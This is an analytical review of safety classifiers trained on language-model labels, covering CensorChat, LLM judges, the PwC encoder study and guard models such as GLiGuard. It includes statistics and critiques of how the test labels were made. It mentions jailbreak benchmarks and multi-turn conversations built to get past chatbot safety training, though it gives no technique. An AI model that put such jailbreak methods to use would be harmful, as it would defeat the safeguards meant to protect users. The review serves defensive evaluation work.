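| 1% | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.16 |

If unsafe texts were as common as in the first test set, the 2024 classifier's precision would be about 57%, slightly lower than the 2023 classifier's. On a service where 1% of texts are unsafe, more than nine in ten flags from either classifier would be wrong. The table doesn't show which classifier is better, because the definition of unsafe content, the platforms and the labelling models changed between versions.

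The calculation also assumes that the safe texts in the 2024 test set are typical, which may not be true. With a recall of 89% and a false positive rate of 10%, the classifier would flag about 18% of its own training texts, although only 10.9% of them are labelled pornographic. A classifier rarely flags texts that much more often than the model that labelled its training data. Qiu and colleagues describe the split into training and test sets as stratified, which would normally give both sets the same share of pornographic texts. They don't explain why the share is so much higher in the test set.

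One possible reason is that they picked extra test texts that the models had already labelled pornographic. The test set would then contain too few of the texts that the classifier lets through, including pornographic ones that it misses. On ordinary conversations, precision would stay near 85%, but recall would fall to about 59%, and F1 would again be about 0.70. Either way, the rise from 0.73 to 0.87 is poor evidence of a better classifier.

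ChatGPT alone labeled the 2023 training texts and marked 23.7% of them as NSFW, while only 12.7% of the test texts ended up with that label after GPT-4 had also judged them. If the two sets contain similar texts and the test labels are right, at least 11 of every 100 training texts are wrongly labeled NSFW, which is nearly half of the NSFW labels. BERT, trained on these labels, flagged about 21% of the test texts, close to ChatGPT's rate on the training texts. Random errors would have averaged out in training, so ChatGPT's false alarms must have followed a pattern that BERT could learn.

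### What self-criticism shows

The CensorChat scores measure how closely BERT agrees with GPT models. In the 2024 version, GPT-4 in effect determined every test label, because a text kept its old label only if GPT-4 agreed with it, either at first or after reconsidering. GPT-4 had to reconsider only when it disagreed with the earlier models. The procedure therefore didn't correct any errors that GPT-4 shared with those models, and whenever GPT-4 changed its answer, the test labels moved closer to those of the models that had labelled BERT's training data.

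Qiu and colleagues did not test the prompted models against independent human labels in either version, so CensorChat can't show whether a service would lose accuracy by replacing a prompted model with BERT. BERT's scores could also be too low, because some of the 900 false alarms in 2023 may be texts that ChatGPT first labelled NSFW and later relabelled. If the first label was right, BERT was right to flag the text, but the test counts the flag as an error.

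Qiu and colleagues defend the 2023 test labels by pointing to the agreement between ChatGPT and GPT-4. The table gives kappa at each stage.

| Texts | First labels | After self-criticism | After manual checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single utterances | 0.742 | 0.890 | 0.900 |
| Replies in context | 0.595 | 0.801 | 0.805 |

By comparison, an existing public NSFW classifier had a kappa of about 0.2 with either model on single utterances. The GPT models clearly apply similar criteria for NSFW content. But the rise in their agreement after self-criticism is little evidence of accuracy, because they reconsidered only the texts on which they disagreed, so agreement could hardly fall. If both models had chosen a label at random for each disputed text, they would have agreed on about half of those texts. Kappa would then have risen from 0.595 to about 0.80 on replies in context, almost exactly the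 measured value, and to about 0.87 on single utterances, close to the measured 0.89.

The models surely did better than chance, but kappa doesn't measure by how much. The figures also suggest that labels moved from NSFW to SFW. If ChatGPT flagged 26% of replies in context, as it did in the training set, and GPT-4 flagged half of those and no others, their kappa would be 0.60. In the finished test set, 11.6% of replies in context are NSFW, so ChatGPT may have withdrawn most of its disputed flags. Those changes may have been correct, but a model that tends to change its answer whenever someone asks it to look for mistakes would produce the same result. Qiu and colleagues also counted an unusable answer from ChatGPT as SFW at this stage, which would have removed further flags.

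The manual checks seem to have changed little. If people had resolved every remaining disagreement and their decisions had replaced the disputed labels in both sets, kappa would have reached 1.

Research on models of that generation gives little reason to trust a general request for self-criticism. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) reports that models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback, and that earlier successes had used the correct answers to guide the process. A survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), found no earlier work in which feedback from a prompted model alone led to successful self-correction on general tasks. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *Confidence v.s. Critique* that self-correction can even lower accuracy. They separately measured how often a model keeps its right answers and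 how often it fixes its wrong ones, which kappa between two models does not show, and found that prompts that improve one rate can worsen the other.

Having a model review its own labels can help when people tell it which mistakes to look for. In *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding*, Dunivin, Noori and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o label emails about software projects for six themes. For each theme, one of the researchers read 60 emails that the model had marked as matching and found that between 8% and 53% were wrong. The team turned the recurring mistakes into instructions for a second round, in which GPT-4o reviewed only its positive labels. This raised F1 against human labels by 0.04 to 0.25. CensorChat's prompt did not list any known mistakes, such as treating any mention of undressing as pornographic.

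It may also help to have a model other than the one that wrote the labels criticize them. In *ACT as Human* (2025), Lin, Shi and colleagues had models estimate the probability that a label was wrong and sent the most suspicious cases to people. On six image and text datasets, a different model usually gave the best results, though self-criticism was often close.

### Borderline texts

Qiu and colleagues trained the 2024 classifier five times on the same data with different random seeds. Precision varied with a standard deviation of 3.1 points and recall with one of 3.7, but F1 varied by only 1.1. The runs therefore seem to differ mostly in how readily they flag a text, with higher recall coming at the price of more false alarms. Qiu and colleagues list some texts on which the runs disagreed with each other or with GPT-4. The milder ones are:

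| Text | GPT-4's label | Runs that flagged it |
|---|---|---|
| "*starts to undress*" | Normal | 3 of 5 |
| "*I pull my pants down*" | Normal | 5 of 5 |
| A character dances "sensually" and keeps eye contact | Normal | 5 of 5 |
| In a shower scene, the chatbot hugs the user and hopes for a memorable night | Pornographic | 2 of 5 |

When the runs split three to two, the random seed decides whether the classifier gets the text right. Averaging the scores of several runs would make these predictions more stable. It would not help with the dance, which all five runs flagged. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the word "sensually" may have been the reason. The shower scene is hard to classify because most of its sexual meaning comes from the user's message, and the reply alone is fairly innocent.

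GPT-4's labels for these texts are defensible, since the 2024 definition requires explicit descriptions meant to arouse. But moderators might flag all four on a service for teenagers and none on an adult platform. Without human labels, we can't tell how many of BERT's "errors" are mistakes and how many are reasonable readings of a vague policy. Qiu and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so the examples don't show how common such texts are.

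Some of the instability may come from the pseudo-labels. In *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* (2025), Lu and Smith trained RoBERTa five times on tweets containing hate speech or offensive language. When people had written the training labels, 88.5% of the predictions were the same in all five runs. That share fell to 77.5% with labels from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and to 47.4% with labels from a 3-billion-parameter one. The models that voted on the CensorChat labels were about as small, though Qiu and colleagues had far more training texts.

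### Students tested on human labels

Several studies train encoders on model-written labels and test them on labels written by people. The broadest is *Knowledge Distillation in Automated Annotation* (2024), by Pangakis and Wolken, which covers 14 classification tasks from published social science research. The original researchers stored their labelled data in password-protected archives, so GPT-4 is unlikely to have seen the labels in training. For each task, Pangakis and Wolken fine-tuned encoders on 1,000 texts labelled either by GPT-4 or by people.

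Two newer studies cover hate speech. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) trained encoders to detect hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments, using labels from GPT-5.2 or from crowdworkers. *Self-Train, Then Buy* (Shubeli, Vilenchik and Golan, 2026) adapted BERT classifiers trained on one hate speech dataset to another, using labels from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, from people or from both. The table's rows use different measures, so scores can be compared only within a row.

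| Study | Teacher | Student | Measure | Model labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and Smith, hate speech | Qwen2.5 7B | RoBERTa | Macro F1 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| Pangakis and Wolken | GPT-4 | BERT | Median F1 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Shubeli and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | BERT | AUROC | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Hakimi and colleagues, 3,800 labels each | GPT-5.2 | ModernGBERT | Macro F1 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
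| Hakimi and colleagues, 24,774 model labels, 3,800 human | GPT-5.2 | ModernGBERT | Macro F1 | 0.77 | 0.73 |

Only labels from the most recent teacher matched or beat human labels. The teacher's strength is the obvious explanation, though the tasks differ too much to prove it. The results also depend on the encoder. Three of the four encoders that Hakimi and colleagues tested did better when trained on all 24,774 labels from GPT-5.2 than on human labels, while a German BERT scored 0.72 with GPT-5.2's labels and 0.74 with human ones. In Pangakis and Wolken's tests, RoBERTa's F1 was 13 points lower with GPT-4's labels than with human labels, and BERT's was three points lower.

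In the TikTok study, GPT-5.2 was a better source of training labels than individual crowdworkers, but this doesn't show that it would be better than a trained moderation team. A single crowdworker wrote each human training label, and agreement between crowdworkers was only moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.43 to 0.49. The test labels came from a majority vote of three or six people.

### Why students flag too much

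Classifiers trained on a language model's labels often raise too many false alarms, as the 2023 CensorChat classifier did. In Pangakis and Wolken's study, BERT trained on GPT-4's labels had a median recall of 0.74 and a precision of 0.50. With human labels, recall was 0.54 and precision 0.71. GPT-4 often marked a text because it contained words loosely connected with the topic, such as labelling a speech as being about immigration because it mentioned a foreign country. A classifier makes the same kind of mistake when it flags a description of a dance because of the word "sensually".

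Teachers over-flag hate speech as well. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), a prompted model labelled as hate 748 texts that people had considered acceptable, and missed 270 that people had labelled as hate. Shubeli and colleagues trained their student only on texts that Llama 3 had labelled with at least 85% confidence, but on HateXplain, one of their three datasets, 35% of these labels were wrong, and nearly all of the errors were false alarms.

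A student that over-flags can still rank texts well. On HateXplain, its AUROC came within about three points of Llama 3's. An operator could therefore correct much of the over-flagging by raising the student's threshold.

A better prompt can prevent some of these errors. When Hakimi and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 directly whether a comment was hostile to immigrants, it flagged 30% of the collection. They then asked whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy and, if so, whether it portrayed these groups negatively, and the share fell to 22%. With 3,800 labels, students trained on the two-question labels scored 2 to 5 points higher. CensorChat's 2023 prompt was a single question without a definition, so a clearer one might have prevented many of ChatGPT's false alarms. Even with two questions, people confirmed only 61% of GPT-5.2's flags in a sample chosen to contain many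 hostile comments.

*ToxiFrench* (2025), which studies French comments, argues that if a teacher model errs mostly by over-flagging, its "safe" labels are more trustworthy than its "unsafe" ones. An operator could accept the safe labels and have people check only the flagged texts. For the 2023 CensorChat training set, people would check about 17,000 texts instead of 72,000.

A much smaller number of human labels can also help. When Shubeli and colleagues added 200 randomly chosen human labels to Llama 3's, the average AUROC was 0.865, compared with 0.765 for the 200 human labels alone. With 2,000 human labels, the averages were closer, at 0.899 and 0.891. The best combination needed 200 to 800 human labels, depending on the pair of datasets, to beat every method that used none. Texts on which BERT and Llama 3 disagreed were especially worth checking, because Llama 3 was wrong on 40% of them,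 compared with 26% of randomly chosen texts. Texts on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 disagreed would probably also have been good choices for human review, and reviewing them would probably have been better than asking the models to reconsider.

The combined method did not work everywhere. On the HatEval dataset's official test set, the student stayed 8 to 11 points below Llama 3 even with 2,000 human labels. Some hashtags and terms appear with hate more often in its training texts than in the official test texts, and others less often, which can mislead a classifier that relies on them.

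Students can also make more confident mistakes. In the TikTok study, encoders trained on human labels had a confidence above 0.90 in 2% to 14% of their errors, depending on the encoder. For encoders trained on GPT-5.2's labels, the share was 11% to 30%. If a service sends only low-confidence verdicts to moderators, the moderators would see fewer of the student's errors.

### Broader safety data

The TikTok and hate speech studies each cover a single kind of harm and include no chatbot conversations. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues, 2026) is closer to what a chatbot operator needs. The researchers used Llama Guard 3, a guard model with 8 billion parameters, to label about 97,000 prompts from public datasets in seven categories of harm. They trained small models on these labels and tested them on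 5,761 harmful and 600 harmless prompts that Llama Guard 3 had not labelled.

| Model | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged | F1 on sexual content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B, the teacher | 73.6% | 4.8% | 0.73 |
| DistilBERT | 77.1% | 10.3% | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, fine-tuned | 70.8% | 3.8% | 0.63 |

DistilBERT caught slightly more harmful prompts than its teacher but raised twice as many false alarms on the harmless ones, many of which were chosen because they look unsafe. On sexual content, both students scored 8 to 10 points of F1 below the teacher. The sexual content scores come from a smaller set of 1,176 harmful prompts and measure whether a model picked the right category, so a sexual prompt that a model put in another category counts as an error.

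The test labels are independent of the teacher, but they are not new human judgements. Cruz Filho and colleagues converted each benchmark's categories into their own seven and did not check how well the converted labels matched human judgements. The experiment shows that a small model can keep much of a guard model's ability. However, they did not compare the students with versions trained on human labels, so it is unclear how much better those versions would have been.

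About two thirds of the training prompts were safe and only some 1,300 concerned self-harm, so Cruz Filho and colleagues gave the rare categories more weight in the loss. When they trained one of the smallest students without this weighting, it caught 26% of harmful prompts instead of 49%.

### The argument from cost

In 2023, Qiu and colleagues justified their method by saying that sending every message on a large service to ChatGPT would be too expensive, and that having crowdworkers label a large training set would take too much time and labour. Both reasons still hold for large services, although labels from models have become much cheaper. In 2024, Pangakis and Wolken put the cost of 1,000 labels at $15 with GPT-4 and $124 with three crowdworkers per text. Hakimi and colleagues paid $28 for GPT-5.2 to label 25,974 comments at late-2025 prices, or about $1.10 per thousand. Their crowdworkers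 cost $83 per thousand, with one person labelling each comment.

At those rates, the 72,000 training labels of the first CensorChat would cost about $78 from GPT-5.2 and $6,000 from crowdworkers. An organisation with its own hardware can pay less. Cruz Filho and colleagues had Llama Guard 3 label all 97,000 prompts in about eight hours on a graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory.

The saving on live messages depends on how many the service handles. At 10 million messages a day, GPT-5.2 would cost about $10,800 daily. DistilBERT would cost $50, based on Tereshchenko and Hämäläinen's estimate of $5 per million messages for gaming chat. The gap is probably wider, since Hakimi and colleagues used OpenAI's batch service, which is cheaper than immediate answers, and TikTok comments are shorter than many chatbot replies. At 10,000 messages a day, GPT-5.2 would cost about $11 daily, and a service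 of that size might reasonably skip the student and prompt the large model directly.

Saving money is a weaker reason for having language models label a test set than a training set. Three crowdworkers could label the 2,000 test texts of the second CensorChat for about $500, or the 10,767 of the first for about $2,700. The work also exposes people to sexual or hateful text, but a test set requires far less of it than a training set. Even a few hundred human labels would have shown whether GPT-4's labels for undressing and dancing match those of the people whose policy the classifier is supposed to enforce.

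## Encoders compared with language models acting as judges

Researchers who test a chatbot's safety usually have a prompted language model, an LLM judge, decide which of its replies are harmful. In June 2026, Jeon and colleagues at the consulting firm PwC tested whether a fine-tuned encoder could replace the judge. Three of their five prompted judges scored higher than the encoders on F1 and two scored lower. However, it is unclear where their test labels came from.

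### Training on the votes of seven judges

Jeon and colleagues collected 9,968 questions, many written to provoke harmful answers, from 14 datasets. They put the questions to 16 chatbots from six companies, either directly or through longer conversations meant to get past the chatbots' safety training. This gave them 563,216 question-reply pairs.

Seven judges then labelled each reply as harmful or safe. Two were the guard models Llama Guard 3 and Llama Guard 4. The other five were general-purpose models with different prompts. Four used prompts from the safety benchmarks StrongReject, SorryBench, *JailbreakBench* (2024) and *AILuminate* (2025), and the fifth was called the Claude judge. A reply counted as harmful if more than half of the judges that returned a verdict labelled it harmful.

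The judges often disagreed, with a kappa of 0.23. Their instructions seem to have mattered more than the model they ran on. StrongReject and the Claude judge both ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, but their kappa was 0.03. SorryBench and AILuminate ran on models from different companies and had a kappa of 0.67. StrongReject tests for compliance with a harmful request, while the Llama Guard models check a reply against a list of forbidden categories.

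A majority vote can average out random mistakes, but here it also mixed several definitions of harm. *aipsy-judge* (2026), which concerns psychological safety, argues against averaging when judges disagree systematically and one of them is an outlier on the most dangerous cases.

To get cleaner labels, Jeon and colleagues made a second training set from only the replies that no judge had flagged and those that at least five of the seven had flagged. About 307,000 pairs remained. Kappa rose to 0.81, as it was bound to, because the rule removes the replies on which the judges disagreed most.

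Agreement also doesn't guarantee that the remaining labels are right. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* estimates how many independent votes a panel of $k$ judges is worth from the average correlation $\bar\phi$ between their errors:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar\phi}$$

The nine judges in that study decided whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so their nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

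Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned Ettin encoders with 150 million and 400 million parameters on the majority labels. They split the data by question, so that all replies to a question went into either training or validation. With a random split of the question-reply pairs, nearly every validation question would also have appeared in training with dozens of other replies. An encoder could then have learned which questions usually get harmful replies and scored well without using the reply itself.

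### Results on new questions

The test used 1,400 prompts from JailbreakBench and AILuminate, neither of which was in the training data. Four chatbots answered each prompt under eight conditions, which produced 42,899 replies after some attempts failed. The encoders' training data included replies from two of the chatbots, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not from GPT-5.4 or GPT-OSS 120B.

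| Detector | F1 | Precision | Recall | Replies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.767 | 0.743 | 0.792 | 5.1% |
| SorryBench prompt, GPT-4o-mini | 0.706 | 0.585 | 0.888 | 7.3% |
| JailbreakBench prompt, Llama 3.3 70B | 0.615 | 0.781 | 0.507 | 3.1% |
| Ettin, 150 million parameters | 0.547 | 0.519 | 0.578 | 4.8% |
| Ettin, 400 million parameters | 0.449 | 0.304 | 0.854 | 13.4% |
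| Llama Guard 4 | 0.385 | 0.440 | 0.342 | 3.5% |
| Claude judge, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.319 | 0.190 | 0.994 | 25.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.309 | 0.236 | 0.447 | 9.1% |
| StrongReject prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.289 | 0.172 | 0.900 | 25.1% |

Prompted judges have both the highest scores in the table and the lowest one, so the table doesn't show that judges are generally better or worse than encoders. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, scored more than twice as high with the SorryBench prompt as the newer Claude Haiku 4.5 did with either of its prompts. The AILuminate judge may have had an advantage, because 1,200 of the 1,400 test prompts come from the benchmark whose rules it applies. None of the judges ran on a leading model of late 2026.

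The smaller encoder has the higher F1, but the two encoders differ mainly in how readily they flag a reply. Their AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, was 0.939 for the smaller encoder and 0.929 for the larger. Jeon and colleagues chose both thresholds on validation data drawn from the training questions, and the larger encoder flagged almost three times as many test replies as the smaller one.

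F1 also doesn't show how much the ranking depends on which errors an operator most wants to avoid. The next table shows the misses and false alarms each detector would produce on 10,000 replies, 480 of them harmful, about the same proportion as in the test. The last three columns add them up, counting a miss as 1, 10 or 50 times as bad as a false alarm. Lower totals are better.

| Detector | Misses | False alarms | Miss counts 1 | Miss counts 10 | Miss counts 50 |
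|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate prompt | 100 | 131 | 230 | 1,130 | 5,130 |
| SorryBench prompt | 54 | 302 | 360 | 840 | 3,000 |
| JailbreakBench prompt | 237 | 68 | 310 | 2,440 | 11,920 |
| Ettin 150M | 203 | 257 | 460 | 2,290 | 10,410 |
| Ettin 400M | 70 | 938 | 1,010 | 1,640 | 4,440 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 316 | 209 | 530 | 3,370 | 16,010 |
| Claude judge | 3 | 2,034 | 2,040 | 2,060 | 2,180 |
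| No detector | 480 | 0 | 480 | 4,800 | 24,000 |

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, AILuminate is best, and the smaller encoder is barely better than no detector. If a miss is ten times as bad, SorryBench is best, and the larger encoder overtakes the smaller one. The Claude judge ranks near the bottom on F1 but is best once a miss is about 34 times as bad as a false alarm. That weighting might suit a service that sends flagged replies to a second, more careful check, but not one that blocks them automatically.

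An encoder also has a threshold that the operator can adjust to suit these priorities, which a yes-or-no judge lacks. The table therefore probably understates how well the encoders can perform.

### Where the correct labels came from

The share of test replies that are truly harmful follows from the published results. Multiplying a detector's precision by the share of replies it flags gives the share that it flags correctly. Dividing by recall then gives the share of all replies that are harmful. For the AILuminate judge,

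$$\frac{0.743 \times 0.051}{0.792} = 0.048$$

Most of the other rows also give 4.8%, or about 2,060 harmful replies. Llama Guard 4 gives 4.5%, and the smaller encoder gives 4.3%. Given its precision and recall, the smaller encoder should have flagged about 5.3% of replies, but the reported figure is 4.79%. That is almost exactly the share of harmful replies, so it may have been entered in the wrong column.

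A share of 4.8% doesn't fit the description of the labels. Jeon and colleagues write that the benchmarks supplied labels for the prompts and that nobody labelled the replies. *JailbreakBench* has 100 harmful and 100 benign requests, and MLCommons, the organisation behind AILuminate, says the other 1,200 prompts cover twelve categories of hazards. If all 1,200 count as harmful, then 93% of the 1,400 prompts are harmful. A judge that flags 25% of replies could then have a recall of at most 27%, but the Claude judge's reported recall is 99.4%.

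Counting only JailbreakBench's harmful requests gives about 7%, which is closer. But a recall of 99.4% would then mean the Claude judge flagged nearly every reply to those requests, including any refusals. The reported scores make sense only if a person or a model labelled the individual replies.

The labels may have come from a majority vote of the seven judges. The judges' recalls add up to 4.9, so on average 4.9 of the seven flagged each reply labelled harmful. This is consistent with a majority vote, which requires at least four, but labels from people could also produce this figure. If the panel did supply the labels, each judge was tested on labels it had helped to produce, and the encoders had trained on labels from the same panel. The scores would then measure agreement with the panel, not with people.

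The order of the judges changes when people supply the labels. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six judges on two sets of replies labelled by people, with five of the judges running on the same underlying model. StrongReject came second on both sets, and JailbreakBench had the lowest F1 on the larger one. In the PwC study, JailbreakBench scored more than twice as high as StrongReject. Mu counted partly successful answers as harmful, which probably favoured StrongReject. The underlying models also differed between the studies, so the labels may not explain the whole reversal.

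### Scores on the clear cases

Jeon and colleagues also report scores on the clear cases in the test set, where the judges largely agreed. The Claude judge's F1 is 0.999 on these cases and 0.319 on the full test, although its verdicts are the same in both. The safe replies in this subset are those that no judge on the panel flagged, so the Claude judge cannot raise a false alarm and its precision is 1.000 by construction, as the researchers note. Its misses are also limited, because each harmful reply was flagged by at least five of the seven judges.

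The encoders' predictions were not used to choose these cases, so the encoders could still make both kinds of mistake. The table compares encoders trained on all the labelled pairs with encoders trained only on the clear ones.

| Encoder | Training pairs | Precision | Recall | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | All | 0.956 | 0.688 | 0.800 | 0.988 |
| 150 million | Clear cases | 0.900 | 0.810 | 0.853 | 0.978 |
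| 400 million | All | 0.984 | 0.750 | 0.851 | 0.993 |
| 400 million | Clear cases | 0.904 | 0.896 | 0.900 | 0.984 |

The paper's text gives different figures, 0.800 for the smaller encoder and 0.894 for the larger. The first matches the table's figure for the version trained on all pairs, but the second matches neither version. The gap between the two sizes is therefore more than nine points in the text, but about five in the table for either kind of training.

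Jeon and colleagues conclude that noisy labels limit the encoders' performance more than their design does. Training on clear cases raised F1 by about five points but lowered precision and AUROC. The encoders trained this way caught more harmful replies because they flagged more replies overall, and they were slightly worse at ranking harmful replies above safe ones. A lower threshold might have given the encoders trained on unfiltered data the same gain. The higher scores on clear cases are also weak evidence of label noise, because the filter removes difficult replies along with mislabelled ones.

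### Harm spread over several turns

Some of the test conversations spread a harmful request over several turns. The encoders saw only the last question and reply, so they could miss harm that depended on what came earlier. The smaller encoder missed 31% of harmful replies to single messages and 33% to 51% of those in the three kinds of longer conversation.

The larger encoder missed 13% of unsafe replies after single messages and between 12% and 18% in longer conversations. It missed the fewest in the type of conversation where the smaller encoder missed the most. Jeon and colleagues attribute the improvement to size, but an encoder that flags almost three times as many replies will miss fewer unsafe ones whatever its size.

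The judges had the same difficulty as the encoders. In this kind of conversation, the JailbreakBench judge missed 57% of harmful replies, compared with 44% after single messages, and the SorryBench judge missed 15%, compared with 9%. The seven judges also agreed least on these conversations, with a kappa of 0.10 in the training data. If the test labels came from similar judges, they are least reliable here.

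An encoder can do well when it receives the whole conversation. In *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026), Hu, Salih and colleagues at the security company Zscaler report an F1 of 0.94 for an encoder-based detector and 0.87 for a prompted Claude Opus 4.7. The test's safe conversations came largely from the same public collections as the detector's training data.

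### How far judges agree with people

In other work from 2026, judges agreed with people almost as well as people agreed with each other when the rubric was specific. In *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests how chatbots handle statements about cultural norms, GPT-5.5 labelled 200 replies as appropriate, evasive or harmful. Its kappa with the final human labels was 0.72, compared with 0.78 between the two annotators. For the harmful category alone, its kappa was 0.80. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), annotators and a judge decided whether replies broke particular rules. Kappa was 0.71 between the judge and the annotators and 0.76 among the annotators, but GPT-5.4 scored only 0.60 on the same task.

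A newer model isn't always closer to the human labels. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared judges on 200 replies using the same rubric. GPT-4o-mini agreed with people on 93%, Claude Haiku 4.5 on 91% and Claude Sonnet 5 on 82%. In 13 of its 14 disagreements, GPT-4o-mini passed a reply that people had called unsafe.

Agreement between judges depends heavily on the kind of harm. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six judges rate replies to about 350 prompts. On violence, crime and similar subjects, the judges agreed on 92% of safety verdicts in English, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.60. On financial advice and other regulated matters, they agreed on 74%, but alpha was −0.04, slightly worse than chance. Most judges called almost all the replies on regulated matters safe, so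 they agreed often without agreeing on which replies were unsafe. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the same replies unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice. Because this disagreement is about policy, a prompt that stated the policy would probably settle much of it.

Judges do worst on replies selected for being hard. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four specialised safety judges with 6,642 human labels on replies to adversarial prompts, and the judges' accuracy was often close to chance. On some subjects, they agreed almost unanimously and were still usually wrong. But people labelled only replies that another judge had already flagged, which left out the many plain refusals that any judge gets right, so accuracy on all replies would be higher. The result still matters for a service that uses one judge to check another's flags, because the second judge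 sees this same kind of sample.

Small changes to a reply can also alter a judge's verdict. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) tested four judges by paraphrasing or reformatting the text they assessed. The judges were fairly stable on yes-or-no safety questions but much less stable when grading essays from 1 to 6. Each test began with only ten examples, so the scores are rough.

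Asking a judge the same question several times and taking the majority verdict improves accuracy little. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) had models choose the better of two answers, a task unrelated to safety. The smallest judge was right 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with a majority of five, because it mostly repeated its mistakes. Stronger judges were less biased, but one of the better ones still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places.

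*HarmMetric Eval* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) also compares an encoder with prompted judges. It pairs each harmful request with four harmful replies and eight harmless ones, including refusals, irrelevant answers and empty promises such as "Sure, here is a step-by-step guide" with no guide after it. A detector earned half credit if it scored all four harmful replies above every refusal or other safe answer, and full credit if it also scored them above the irrelevant and empty ones. A RoBERTa classifier scored 0.61 out of 1, while GPT-4o scored between 0.51 and 0.75 across four prompts.

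The encoder thus fell within the range of the prompted judges, as the encoders did in the PwC study. It was better than all four at telling harmful replies from empty promises. The JailbreakBench prompt includes an explicit instruction to treat such promises as safe, but GPT-4o still gave them an average harm score of 0.96 out of 1.

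## Encoders compared with guard models in accuracy, speed and cost

Unlike a prompted language model, a fine-tuned encoder has been trained on labelled examples. It is also much smaller, so either difference could explain why one outperforms the other. Guard models help to separate these explanations because they are large generative models that have also been trained on labelled examples. Researchers can measure the effect of fine-tuning by comparing a guard model with the same model before fine-tuning, and the effect of using a larger model by comparing the guard model with an encoder trained on the same data.

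### How guard models answer

Llama Guard answers "safe" or "unsafe" and names the categories violated. It has several successors, which use different training data and answer in different forms. ShieldGemma answers "yes" or "no" to a question about one type of harm. WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2024, gives three verdicts at once: whether the request is harmful, whether the reply refuses it, and whether the reply is harmful. Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba's Qwen team, has up to 8 billion parameters and writes a safety label and a category. It was trained on 1.19 million labelled prompts and replies, according to *The Forgotten Shield* (2026).

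A generative model takes longer to give a longer answer, because it computes the tokens one after another. *REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 3.4 tokens per verdict for Llama Guard 4, 12.5 for the largest Qwen3Guard and 20.9 for WildGuard.

Qwen3Guard can also label a text "controversial", which counts as unsafe in its strict mode and safe in its loose mode. In tests by Liu and colleagues, the 8-billion-parameter version had an F1 of 68.5 on ToxicChat in strict mode and 82.7 in loose mode. On Aegis SafetyTest, another set of prompts, strict mode scored 91.6 and loose mode 76.2. The better mode thus depends on how strict the annotators were. The averages in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) use the better mode for each benchmark, but an operator has to choose a mode without knowing the right answers. On the six prompt benchmarks that Liu and colleagues used,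 picking the better mode each time gives an average of 90.8, compared with 87.1 for always using loose mode and 86.3 for always using strict mode.

### GLiGuard

Fastino Labs released GLiGuard in May 2026, arguing that guard models waste computation by generating text to solve a classification problem. GLiGuard is an encoder with 0.3 billion parameters, built on DeBERTa. Its input lists each task's name and possible labels, with a marker before each label, followed by the text to be judged. Because an encoder mixes information in both directions, the vector at each label's marker reflects both the text and the other labels. A small network turns that vector into a single value. For tasks with exactly one right label, such as "safe" or "unsafe", a softmax then converts the values into probabilities, as in BERT's classifier. Unlike BERT's classifier, which needs new weights for each new label,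 GLiGuard uses the same small network for every label. In one pass, it can judge whether a text is safe, sort it into 14 categories of harm, and look for 11 jailbreak strategies.

The developers trained GLiGuard on WildGuardTrain, the dataset used to train WildGuard. The dataset has no labels for their harm categories or jailbreak strategies, so they used GPT-4.1 to label the unsafe texts. At each training step, they also shuffled the labels and left out each one with 15% probability, so that the model would not depend on a fixed list of labels.

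The table gives average F1 from *GLiGuard*. The second and fourth columns of scores recalculate the averages without certain test sets.

| Model | Parameters | Prompts, five sets | Prompts, three sets | Replies, four sets | Replies, without SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard | 7 billion | 89.4 | 82.8 | 69.3 | 71.3 |
| Qwen3Guard | 8 billion | 88.7 | 81.3 | 84.1 | 88.6 |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 88.0 | 80.6 | 82.4 | 88.5 |
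| GLiGuard | 0.3 billion | 87.7 | 80.6 | 82.7 | 82.1 |
| NemoGuard | 8 billion | 84.6 | 83.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 82.5 | 72.4 | 70.8 | 80.3 |
| ShieldGemma | 27 billion | 69.6 | 68.8 | 66.5 | 71.2 |

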